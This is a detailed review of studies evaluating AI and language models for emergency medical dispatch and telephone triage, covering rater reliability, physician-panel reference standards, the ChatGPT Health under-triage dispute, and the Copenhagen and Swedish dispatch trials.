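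The same version gives the most direct evidence on whether popular models are safe. On LMArena, a public website, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer, which is close to rating helpfulness. Models that did better there also tended to be safer on NOHARM (correlation 0.64), as did models that did better on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions (0.61). Squaring these correlations shows that LMArena results account for about 41% of the variation in safety and GPQA-Diamond results for about 37%.

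So preference carries some information about safety, and a model that people consistently dislike is probably a poor choice for a dispatch centre. But neither LMArena nor any other outside benchmark correlated significantly with completeness, the share of cases in which a model recommended every highly appropriate action. The best model did this in 67% of cases and the worst in 28%. Preference therefore seems least informative about omissions, which accounted for most of the severe harm.

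The reported share of omissions may be too high, because the automated grader often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. The results also may not apply to emergency calls, since the cases were written consultations between doctors about mostly non-urgent problems. A specialist may fill in an implied step, but a frightened caller with no medical training probably won't.

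### Whether readers notice what is wrong

An overall rating could still protect patients if physicians spotted dangerous errors and marked the advice down. In a 2025 experiment, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients and asked primary care physicians to review the drafts before sending them. The physicians missed most of the errors and sent some of the faulty drafts unchanged.

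Those physicians were clearing an inbox, while a rater knows the text is under evaluation and may read it more critically. But a rater who has to judge empathy and clarity is still not looking for omissions, and *First, do NOHARM* points out that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks just like a complete one.

In their randomized study, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases, two of them with GPT-5.4 available. Access to the AI improved the plans, but the physicians often left out appropriate recommendations it had made. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the AI's. Physicians reviewing AI advice can evidently discard good recommendations as well as accept bad ones.

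Raters can also approve material that has a flaw they weren't asked about. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026), two emergency nurses rated 50 AI-written triage conversations for realism and relevance, and most received "excellent" or "good". In a separate safety test, GPT-5.2 under-triaged 68.5% of the most urgent cases when it had only the patient's recorded data, and 5.5% when it also had the conversation.

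The apparent gain in safety is large, but the model that wrote the conversations had been given the correct urgency and told to make each patient behave accordingly. GPT-5.2 may therefore have picked up hints about the right answer from the conversations. When the team compared 50 of them with the patients' records, all the clinical information was either in the records or rephrased from them. A nurse could truthfully call a conversation realistic and have no reason to suspect that it contained such hints.

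Teams could measure how many errors their raters miss by planting some in the transcripts, which for an omission only requires deleting a line. Suppose a team hides 20 dangerous transcripts among the others and the raters catch 12, a detection rate of 60%. If the raters find no failures in 100 ordinary calls, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5%, instead of the 3% it would be if they caught every failure. With only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, but even a rough estimate is better than assuming that raters notice everything.

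### Evidence from human telephone triage

Researchers faced the same problem with human call-takers long before language models. *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (Huibers, Smits and colleagues, 2011) reviewed studies of phone lines where nurses, doctors or other staff decide how soon a caller needs care. In ten studies covering 4,934 unselected real patients, triage was safe for 97% of patients on average. The average was 89% in five studies of highly urgent patients and 46% in ten studies that used simulated patients with high-risk problems, where individual studies ranged from 9% to 100%.

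The high average and the low one can both be true of the same service. If 5% of callers had a high-risk problem, and staff handled 46% of those callers and all other callers safely, triage would be safe for 97.3% of callers overall. An average over ordinary calls is therefore very weak evidence of safety in the few calls where a mistake could kill.

Huibers and colleagues attribute part of the gap to method. The simulated cases had correct answers fixed in advance, so mistakes were easy to detect, whereas experts reviewing a real call could defend a range of decisions. Many unsafe decisions also do no harm because patients often ring back or see a doctor soon afterwards, but a patient in cardiac arrest has no time to do either.

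Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008) had callers pose as patients at 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres for *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, one of the larger simulated-patient studies. They checked the final advice and compared the staff's questions with a list agreed beforehand. Scoring both exposes calls in which the staff reached the right answer by luck. According to the editorial *Telephone triage in out of hours call centres*, the outcome was appropriate in 58% of calls, and staff underestimated the urgency in 41%.

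Danish researchers later developed a questionnaire that rates communication and safety separately, the Assessment of Quality in Telephone Triage (AQTT). It has 11 items on medical content, nine on communication and four on the rater's overall impressions, one of which is patient safety. One of the medical items asks whether the call-taker recognised and acted on possible signs of life-threatening illness. Another grades the triage decision on a seven-point scale from severe under-triage to severe over-triage. On most items, the lowest score means that the call-taker wrongly left something out, with possible consequences for the patient's safety, according to *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation*, a Norwegian study that used the AQTT.

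In Graversen and colleagues' study, 24 physicians divided up 1,294 real out-of-hours calls and rated them with the AQTT. Nurses using decision software under-triaged 3.7% of their calls to a clinically relevant degree, compared with 7.3% for general practitioners. The nurses were also better at identifying the problem and asking the essential questions. Yet the raters gave the nurses a lower median score for overall quality (6 out of 10, compared with 7 for the general practitioners). Had they recorded only overall quality, the general practitioners would have looked better despite under-triaging about twice as often.

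The lower score may have been fair. Nurses' calls took almost two minutes longer on average, and nurses over-triaged 9.1% of callers, compared with 4.3% for general practitioners. The raters' preference for their own profession may also have contributed to the lower score. Each under-triage judgment was also one physician's opinion, made without knowing what happened to the patient. Still, the same raters reached different conclusions when asked specifically about danger.

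The overall safety score was no more informative. Its median was 8 out of 10 for both nurses and general practitioners. But in calls where possible signs of life-threatening illness were relevant, raters judged that nurses handled those signs poorly 37% of the time and general practitioners 43% of the time.

### When good communication protects the patient

A good argument for helpfulness ratings is that a dispatcher can save a collapsed patient only if the caller understands and cooperates. Li and colleagues rely on this argument when they link the qualities that physicians rated to patient outcomes. Researchers have also looked for this link in serious cases. *Factors affecting communication during telephone triage in medical call centres* includes a Swedish study by Ernesäter and colleagues that compared communication in 26 calls that led to malpractice claims with 26 matched calls. The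 review counts the call-taker's communication strategy among the factors that matter.

The point about communication is right, but it supports asking raters narrower questions than "was the advice helpful?". They could judge whether the caller would have understood each instruction, whether the dispatcher gave one instruction at a time, and whether the dispatcher checked that compressions had started. Thanking the caller or apologising for the questions is pleasant but matters much less.

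Reassuring a caller also takes only a few seconds. The dispatcher in the example of the two-minute delay could have been just as kind while asking about breathing first, so developers don't need to make an agent brusque to make it safe.

Simulated calls are a poor test of how much tone matters, because the caller is usually another AI, and how patiently it behaves depends on its prompt. Researchers could instead have volunteers call a dispatcher agent from a room with a resuscitation dummy on the floor. Half would hear warm instructions and the other half blunt ones with the same medical content. Comparing the two groups' times to first compression would show how much of the helpfulness score should count towards safety.

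### Questions that ask about harm

Raters could record harm directly with four more questions. The right-hand column applies them to the call with the two-minute delay.

| Question | Form of answer | The delayed call |
|---|---|---|
| What is the worst harm this call could plausibly have caused? | None, mild, moderate, severe or death | Death |
| How likely was that harm? | A range, such as 1–10% | The rater's estimate of the added risk |
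| Which critical steps did the dispatcher omit or take too late? | Items from a list fixed in advance | Checked breathing too late |
| When did the dispatcher give the first life-saving instruction? | Seconds, or the number of dispatcher turns | After more than three minutes |

The first question has precedents in other uses of AI. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians checked 356 AI-written notes for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. They scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. Naming the types of error prompts raters to look for each one. Scoring the harm of uncorrected errors also suits an agent that handles calls alone, since no colleague is listening to correct it.

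Raters need to judge severity and likelihood separately because a small chance of death and a large chance of a bruised rib require different remedies. Likelihood is the weakest of the four questions because answering it requires the same kind of guesswork that divided the hospital reviewers.

The list of critical steps should be based on the patient's real condition, which the designers of a simulated call know. If it were based on the dispatcher's label, an agent that mistook a cardiac arrest for a faint would be graded on the steps for fainting and might pass. *IatroBench* (2026) scores omissions separately, rating the harm from what a model leaves out on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scenario, GPT-5.2's answer scored 4, while the other five models' answers scored 1 or 2.

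Software could extract the time to the first life-saving instruction from every call, without any clinical opinion. Text simulations have no realistic clock, but counting the turns before that instruction would still help identify dispatchers who ask too many questions first.

Averaging the four answers into one score would bring back the original problem. NOHARM avoids part of it by giving a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one. It also counts an error as severe only if all three physicians agree, and otherwise moves it down a level. That rule makes sense for comparing models, because one harsh rater can't distort the ranking. But when deciding whether an agent is safe enough to answer emergency calls, a single "severe" rating should be enough to send the call back to the whole panel.

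## Physician consensus as the right answer in triage tests

A count of triage errors is only as good as the reference standard behind it, which a small panel of physicians usually sets.

### How a panel settles on an answer

A panel of physicians might have to decide how urgently to treat a man whose wife reports that he has fainted and is snoring. Each physician first picks an urgency level alone, so that a senior colleague can't sway the others. If they differ, they discuss the case until they agree, or another physician makes the final decision (adjudication). Published guidelines can settle some disagreements. When two neighbouring levels both seem reasonable, the panel can accept either.

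Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, used this method to test the consumer health service that OpenAI launched that January. Ramaswamy compiled guidelines from 56 professional societies, and he and two other physicians then labelled the cases independently. They gave 30 cases a single right answer and accepted two neighbouring triage levels for the other 30. Their agreement was very high (Fleiss' kappa 0.90). Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, called them "three independent physicians" in its press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). They labelled the cases separately, but all three co-wrote the study and worked from the same guidelines, which makes agreement easier.

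Clinicians agreed much less in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), with a kappa of 0.50. Fifty clinicians rated 112 psychiatric vignettes using only a case summary and definitions of the four urgency levels, and each vignette received five to eight ratings. Psychiatric urgency is probably harder to judge, so the two kappas don't show which panel was better. The researchers called a vignette clear if at least 75% of its raters chose the same level, and 62 of the 112 met that threshold. A vignette with five raters could therefore count as clear even if one of them chose a different level.

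### Two illnesses behind the 52%

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version had only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs or laboratory results. They varied each of the 60 vignettes in 16 ways by changing the patient's race and gender, adding a friend or relative who played down the symptoms, and adding an obstacle to getting care. This produced 960 responses.

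The prompt required ChatGPT Health to explain its advice in at most 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence. The letters were A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) and D (go to the emergency department now). It could use only the information in the message and had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

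Where the panel had set a single right answer, the system did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. It was right in 93% of responses for level B and 77% for level C, but 35% for level A and 48% for level D. In 33 of the 64 responses to level D emergencies (52%), it under-triaged the case to level C.

All 64 responses concerned just two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables. The asthma patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, low oxygen, a poor breathing test result and raised carbon dioxide together pointed to impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health often mentioned such warning signs but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full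 sentences as reassuring.

A journal reviewer objected that the variations had barely changed the answers, so the system had not really faced 960 separate tests. By then, the team had added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Pooling these responses with those for the original emergencies gives an under-triage rate of 17%. The press release mentions the good performance on textbook cases but still states that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases physicians considered emergencies.

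The rate also depends heavily on the label for asthma. For suspected appendicitis and bleeding in the upper gut, the panel accepted either C or D. If it had done the same for asthma, only ketoacidosis would have counted as a clear emergency in the original test, and the under-triage rate would have been 5 of 32, or 16%.

### The dispute over letters and questions

The same reviewer had asked the team to let the model answer freely, as it would with a real patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that letter answers made the scoring reproducible. They confirmed they had tried only one prompt template and conceded that a forced choice might suppress hedged advice. After publication, OpenAI made a similar objection. According to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, a spokesperson said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health.

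Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues first posted their reply in March, arguing that the forced letter answers and the ban on clarifying questions had distorted the result. They tested this objection in two experiments in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026).

In one experiment, five models answered 17 new scenarios that language models had drafted under a physician's direction. The models chose the right urgency 63.6% of the time under exam-style rules and 70.1% when they answered patient-style messages freely. The gap was far larger in one asthma case. When required to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. Each recommended it in all 25 runs when answering in prose. The two Claude models got every run right in both formats.

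Adding the ban on questions made little difference in a smaller test. GPT-5.2 stayed at 5 correct answers out of 10, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 7. But nobody would have answered a model's questions, so the test couldn't show what a model gains by asking.

In the other experiment, the team tested six models on the original 60 vignettes. A language model first rewrote each vignette as a patient's message, and was meant to do so without adding or removing facts. A physician who had not seen the models' answers compared every rewrite with its source and found that eight had changed the content or the urgency. The team replaced those eight.

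This time, free answers did slightly worse. With the original prompt, 81.8% of answers fell within the range the panel accepted. Removing only the answer rules lowered this to 80.6%. With the patient-style message, the models scored 78.7% in prose and 84.4% when they had to reply with a letter.

The format mattered much more in the emergencies. The table shows how often the systems sent each patient to the emergency department. The figures for ChatGPT Health cover all 16 variations, while those for the six models cover only the basic one, in which the patient is a white man, no relative plays down his symptoms, and he faces no obstacle to care. Two AI judges converted the prose answers into letters, and a range means the judges disagreed.

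| Patient | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Original wording, prose answer | Patient's wording, prose answer | Patient's wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with laboratory results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 1–5 of 6 | 3–6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 5–6 of 6 | 7–8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
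| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 51.6% | 16.7% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

When the models answered the patient-style messages in prose, the judges gave a C ("within 24–48 hours") to every answer that counted as under-triage. Yet the models typically told the asthma patient to go to an urgent care clinic or the emergency department within hours. They told the diabetic patient without laboratory results to check his glucose and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or he couldn't check. The scale has no letter for "today", so the judges had to round this advice to "now" or "within 24–48 hours".

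Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the prose answers to patient-style messages made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question. The test ended before the patient could reply.

The two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the models under test, so a physician checked a sample of 24 answers that included many hard ones. On 15 disputed answers, the physician always agreed with at least one judge about what the model had recommended. But the physician's own choice of urgency fell within the original panel's accepted range for only 6 of them. The team had picked these answers because they were disputed, so the panel's labels are probably less contentious overall. However, the physician did reject the panel's emergency label for asthma, and most of the 52% depends on that label.

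Fraile Navarro and colleagues have since withdrawn their broadest claim. In the title of the earlier version, they blamed the format, "not model capability", but they now accept that natural conversation does not generally fix poor triage.

### What survives of each side

The format can't explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. Under the original rules, the six models sent the asthma patient with worrying measurements to the emergency department every time, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16 responses. GPT-5.2 also recommended emergency care in all 32 variations of the two symptom-only emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence, another medical AI product, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the same benchmark. Part of the gap may come from the underlying model, since Ramaswamy and colleagues' log lists a small version of GPT-5 as the model behind ChatGPT Health.

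Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest comparing the six models with ChatGPT Health's answers to the basic variation alone, in which it under-triaged one of four emergencies. This comparison is too favorable to ChatGPT Health, because on the symptom-only asthma case it chose D in the basic variation but C in the other 15.

They are still right on their main point, that 52% is not the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, let alone the rate for AI chatbots. Ramaswamy and colleagues also argued that the system was unlikely to do better with incomplete messages from real patients. The six models did slightly better with patient-style wording when they had to answer by choosing a letter, but those messages still contained every fact. Neither team tested ChatGPT Health in an ordinary conversation.

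Of the two disputed rules, the one forcing an AI to commit is reasonable for emergency dispatch, because a dispatcher has to choose a priority. The ban on questions is unreasonable because asking them is most of a dispatcher's job. Conditional advice such as "go now if your ketones are high" is also less useful on an emergency call, because the dispatcher can ask and then decide.

### Labels from working triage staff

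A panel of three can label 60 vignettes but not tens of thousands of patients. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) instead used the urgency levels that 25 emergency physicians had assigned on duty to 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki. The physicians used the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Seven models from 2025 then rated the same patients' urgency from the written records.

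The best model, DeepSeek, reached a weighted kappa of 0.467, which is only moderate agreement. Weighting makes large disagreements count more than small ones. GPT-5 in its instant mode scored lowest, at 0.176. DeepSeek's score also excludes the 9.6% of patients for whom its output was unusable, and who would still need an answer in a live service.

The large sample makes the kappa precise (95% confidence interval 0.457 to 0.476), but it doesn't show who was right when a model and a physician disagreed. The physicians could see their patients, while the models had only age, symptoms and any vital signs the physician had recorded. No second physician labelled the same patients independently, so it is unclear what kappa a competent human would have reached. The researchers also did not track the patients' outcomes.

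*Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used 1,057 real conversations between triage nurses and patients at three Korean hospitals, with the nurse's decision as the reference standard. To check these decisions, two experienced emergency physicians reviewed 50 of the cases without knowing the nurse's choice, and a third settled any differences. The physicians agreed with the nurse in 46 cases and considered the patient more urgent than the nurse had in the other four.

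If that sample is typical, about 8% of the nurses' labels were too low, although with only 50 cases the true figure could be from about 2% to 19%. A model that gave one of those cases the correct, higher rating could lose a point for over-triage. Still, these labeling errors are too few to explain the models' results, since even the most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the nurses' split between urgent and non-urgent in only 73.8% of cases.

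Lee and colleagues also examined 62 cases where the three best models agreed with one another but not with the nurse. They attributed four of these disagreements to the nurse. In 12 others, the models rated the patient too low because nobody mentioned in the conversation that a clinic or another hospital had referred the patient, which the nurse knew. The study left out the two most urgent levels because asking those patients for consent could have delayed treatment. Its results therefore don't apply to the patients for whom a dispatcher's decision matters most.

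### Confident mistakes in psychiatric triage

Weilnhammer and colleagues gave each of 15 chatbots all the relevant facts of a vignette in one long message. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, each time recommending assessment within 24–48 hours. Some of their explanations described the person's severe deterioration but cited the absence of suicidal intent or violence.

These figures use the urgency levels that the researchers planned when they had GPT-5.4 write the vignettes. If emergencies are instead defined as the vignettes that at least 75% of clinicians placed at the top level, there were 35 misses in 430, or 8.1%. The choice of reference standard and the answer format both mattered less here than in the dispute over ChatGPT Health. The chatbots recognised 94.4% of emergencies when they answered with a letter and 96.2% when they gave a one-sentence recommendation.

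The chatbots' stated confidence was high for all 23 missed emergencies, but it was also high for 95.6% of all their ratings. Even if confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, there would be roughly a one in three chance that all 23 misses came with high confidence. Stated confidence wasn't especially high when the chatbots were wrong, but it was useless as a warning, so a dispatch centre couldn't rely on it to decide which calls to pass to a human.

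The chatbots achieved their low miss rate partly by exaggerating urgency. Of 786 wrong answers, 763 were over-triage, and the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. An ambulance service that followed such advice could run out of ambulances.

### A finished vignette and an unfolding call

The psychiatric messages had a median length of 564 words. A frightened caller doesn't begin with such a long, carefully worded account, and the dispatcher has to start making decisions after the first few words. In a vignette, somebody has already asked the questions, removed irrelevant details and made sure the decisive symptom is included.

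Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested how six models triage patients when the facts arrive gradually. They stopped conversations between a triage nurse and a patient at five points and asked the models for an urgency level each time. The first stop came after four turns, when the patient had described the main problem, and the last came at the end. AI wrote 425 of the conversations from hospital records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50.

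Given the complete written record, the models had weighted kappas of 0.592 to 0.701. Every model did worse on the conversations, and giving them more of the conversation did not significantly improve their scores. Removing the opening exchange changed the models' scores at every later stopping point, while removing turns from the middle made almost no difference, so the models had evidently settled on an answer based on the opening complaint.

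When the researchers asked, the models could pick out warning signs from the rest of the conversation, so they had not overlooked the later information. Yet the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could measure gave the right answer a lower probability as the conversation went on. All six models under-triaged some of the most urgent patients at every stop. Letting the models reason at length before answering didn't solve the problem.

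Three expert clinicians also judged 50 of the AI-written conversations, and both they and the models could choose when to answer. The clinicians usually waited longer. Their weighted kappas were between 0.887 and 0.943, while the best model's was 0.295. The clinicians' scores are very high for triage, perhaps because conversations that an AI wrote from cases of known urgency contain clearer clues than real conversations. If so, the models failed to use clues that the clinicians caught. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may do better.

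This pattern would be dangerous on the call about the collapsed husband. If his wife first says "he's fainted" and mentions the snoring a minute later, a model that has already classified the call as fainting may report the snoring accurately but leave the priority unchanged. DispatchMAS reclassifies the call at every turn, but that helps only if the model gives the new fact enough weight.

Waiting for the whole story doesn't solve the problem either, because a patient in cardiac arrest needs compressions within minutes. A panel that labels only the finished conversation can't say when the dispatcher should have acted. It could instead label the call turn by turn. After "he's fainted", the right answer is to ask about breathing, and after "he's snoring", it is to treat the case as a possible cardiac arrest. Even in the conversations that Srirag and colleagues used, a nurse asked the questions,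 so the models never had to generate any.

### Following a guideline

Having the model follow a written guideline is one way to rely less on physicians' opinions. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for telephone triage, built using 314 commercial guidelines that nurses already follow. Each guideline is a list of yes/no questions, ordered from those that require an ambulance to those that allow care at home.

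The system starts from a nurse's written note of the call. The model extracts the patient's age, sex and main problem, and software narrows the 314 guidelines to a shortlist, from which the model selects one. The model then answers every question in that guideline. One question, for example, is whether the patient is vomiting red blood or material like coffee grounds, with an exception for a few red streaks that appeared only once. Ordinary software finds the most urgent question answered "yes" and returns the recommendation attached to it. The model never chooses the urgency itself, so a reviewer can trace each decision to a particular question.

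ALLMTS gave the right recommendation in 95% of 566 test scenarios. Without the guidelines, the same model, GPT-5.2, was right in 47% and over-triaged 44%. On a subset of 50 scenarios, ALLMTS was right in 98%, compared with 94.4% for a panel of five expert nurses, a difference of about two scenarios.

But the organisation that writes the guidelines also wrote the scenarios, building each one to test a particular guideline question. Its editors revised or discarded scenarios on which they disagreed. Pasting the selected guideline into the prompt raised the model's accuracy to 90%, so most of the improvement came from access to the guideline. Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge the circularity of giving a model guidelines and then testing it on scenarios written to match them.

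Accuracy fell to 41% and 58% on two outside sets of vignettes. In more than half of the errors on the lower-scoring set, the system gave no answer. Clinical experts thought many of the outside vignettes contained too little information to judge without a follow-up question, which a nurse would ask but this version of ALLMTS cannot.

The system also treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent. If the note says that a man fainted but doesn't mention his breathing because nobody asked, the system answers "no" to "is he struggling to breathe?" That may be reasonable for a tidy note by an experienced nurse, but on an emergency call it could make a patient seem less ill than he is. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can record an answer as unknown and then ask the caller or hand over to a nurse.

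A model that follows a guideline is right only if the guideline is right and the facts it receives are true. Better compliance would apparently not have helped in five of the 18 potentially preventable deaths in the Danish audit. The argument for a system like ALLMTS is that its developers can find out whether a failure occurred because the guideline was wrong, the model misread the note or the note left something out.

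### Where a consensus can mislead

A panel often has more information than the dispatcher could have had. In the ChatGPT Health test, the symptom-only version of each emergency had the same label as the version with measurements. In one case, the version with measurements includes laboratory results that confirm ketoacidosis, while the other describes only a thirsty, slightly nauseous man with type 1 diabetes. Sending him to hospital may well be right, but asking for his glucose reading first is also sensible, and many patients with diabetes could provide one. To set a fair standard for a dispatcher, the panel should see only what the caller has said so far, without knowing the diagnosis.

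Physicians can also agree on a wrong answer. Ramaswamy's panel agreed closely on its labels, yet one physician from outside the team disputed the asthma label. That physician may be wrong, and the guidelines support the panel's label. Researchers could make such disputes visible by recruiting some panel members from other services or countries and publishing each member's original choice alongside the final label. They could then report the under-triage rate with and without the contested cases.

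Even when physicians all agree on the right priority for a call, that priority may not match the patient's eventual diagnosis. Suppose a man reports a sudden tearing pain in his chest and the dispatcher sends an ambulance with lights and siren. If the hospital finds a strained muscle, the dispatcher was still right to send it. Another caller describes mild indigestion and denies every warning symptom, so the dispatcher gives the call a low priority, but the patient is having a heart attack. A panel reviewing that call might approve the decision, while a count based on diagnoses would record it as under-triage.

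Both judgments are useful, because one assesses the dispatcher and the other assesses the danger to the patient. If researchers score an AI only against the panel, it can match every label while patients like the man with indigestion still come to harm. If they score it only on diagnoses, they may reward a lucky guess or penalize a reasonable precaution. Vital signs taken when the ambulance arrives, the measure used in the Uppsala trial, avoid some of these problems.

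## What happened when dispatch and triage AI met real callers and staff

AI advice can help the collapsed man only if a dispatcher or caller acts on it in time. Five studies have examined what happened when real people had to use such advice. Two, in dispatch centres in Copenhagen and central Sweden, tested older kinds of machine learning rather than language models. The other three tested language models outside emergency dispatch, one with members of the British public and two in Kenyan clinics.

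### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Copenhagen's emergency line received 226,130 calls between September 2018 and December 2019. The model Blomberg and colleagues were testing processed 169,049 of them and missed the rest because its servers were too small and were sometimes down. Software transcribed each call, and the model, which was not a large language model, used the words so far to estimate the likelihood of cardiac arrest every second.

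Of the processed calls, 1,110 were for cardiac arrests that the Danish registry later confirmed and that no ambulance crew had witnessed. The model detected 85.0% of these arrests and dispatchers detected 77.5%, but the model also raised many more false alarms. Only 17.8% of its alerts were for real arrests (its positive predictive value), compared with 55.8% of the calls in which dispatchers suspected one.

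Whenever the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, the software randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it. This happened in 5,242 calls. The team excluded 4,588 of them, which left 654 arrests. Most were excluded because the registry showed no cardiac arrest, and others because someone had already started CPR or had already called about the same patient.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
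|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time to recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Mean time to CPR instructions | 151 seconds | 149 seconds |
| Patient regained a heartbeat | 101 (31.8%) | 97 (28.9%) |

The differences in recognition (p = 0.15), CPR instructions and the two times were not statistically significant. The last row is the closest thing to a patient outcome in the trial. Blomberg and colleagues listed it among the patients' characteristics and did not test the difference, but a gap of three percentage points could easily arise by chance in groups of this size.

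The alerts may still have improved recognition. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better. A gain of five points would matter to a city with hundreds of cardiac arrests a year, and this trial could easily have missed it.

### Why a more sensitive model changed so little

Part of the explanation is which calls entered the trial. The trial counted an arrest only if the model had flagged it, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without any alert, compared with 77.5% of all arrests. This suggests that the model also missed many of the arrests that dispatchers missed. Both depend on what the caller says, and perhaps those callers said little that pointed to an arrest.

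The alerts therefore could not have helped much. The team had based the size of the trial on a gap of 10 percentage points between the model and the dispatchers, as an earlier study had found. With 90.5% already recognised, even following every alert could have added only 9.5 points.

The alerts also gave dispatchers only a short head start, appearing on average 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. In calls where the alert was hidden, it would have appeared 22 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. Dispatchers who could see the alert evidently carried on with their questions and recognised the arrest about as soon as they would have without it.

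Dispatchers had some reason to distrust the alerts. Of the 2,581 calls in which they were due to see one, 2,122 turned out not to be confirmed arrests, so the alert was wrong more than four times out of five. Staff who see that many false alarms learn to trust their own judgment instead. This habit may have deprived patients of a chance of survival in the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed despite an alert.

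Following every alert would have added fewer urgent responses than the false alarm rate suggests, because in almost two-thirds of the false alarms the patient got the full cardiac arrest response anyway. Many of these patients must have seemed gravely ill. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers in both groups had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra urgent responses for each additional arrest recognised. These might be worthwhile, since unneeded chest compressions do little harm, but each full response also ties up a physician's critical care unit.

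The alert's design probably didn't help. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool did not explain its predictions. A dispatcher who saw the warning could not tell whether the model had reacted to a description of gasping or to a misheard word. If the alert had shown the caller's words, such as "he's making a snoring noise," the dispatcher could have checked them with the next question.

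Blomberg and colleagues offer two further explanations. They regret not training the dispatchers more thoroughly to use the alerts. They also note that the same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so they might have learned from the alerts and become better at recognising arrests without them, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups. The trial provides no direct evidence of this.

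Dispatchers in each group recognised more than nine in ten arrests but started CPR instructions in fewer than two-thirds. In a few calls, 25 in all, the caller could not reach the patient, but the rest of the gap is harder to explain from the published figures. A tool that only improves recognition cannot help a patient whose dispatcher recognises the arrest but doesn't get anyone to start compressions.

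### Choosing who gets the first free ambulance

The Swedish trial, known as MADLAD, instead tested how ambulance dispatchers chose which of several waiting low-priority patients would get an ambulance that had become free. The dispatcher selected the patients in the software, which randomly assigned the situation to one of two groups. In one group, the software marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was not. In the other, it calculated the scores but hid them. In both groups, the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and then chose a patient.

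The model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and was again not a language model. It drew on 2,367 pieces of information, including the patient's age, the nurse's answers to a structured questionnaire and common words in the nurse's notes.

Spangler and colleagues analysed 1,245 situations involving 2,764 patients, with a median age of 77. The first ambulance went to the sickest patient in 68.3% of situations with the tool and 62.5% without it (odds ratio 1.28, 95% CI 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047).

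Choosing a patient at random would have been right in 55.7% of situations, partly because the team counted ties as correct. Staff without the tool beat chance by about 7 percentage points, and staff with it by almost 13. That is a real improvement in a hard task, if the result holds. Even with the tool, nearly a third of the first ambulances went to someone other than the sickest patient.

It is uncertain whether the finding holds. The team had planned to include 1,500 situations but stopped early because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Stopping for that reason is less worrying than stopping because the results look good, and the team had written its main analysis scripts before extracting the outcome data. But the smaller sample made the estimate imprecise.

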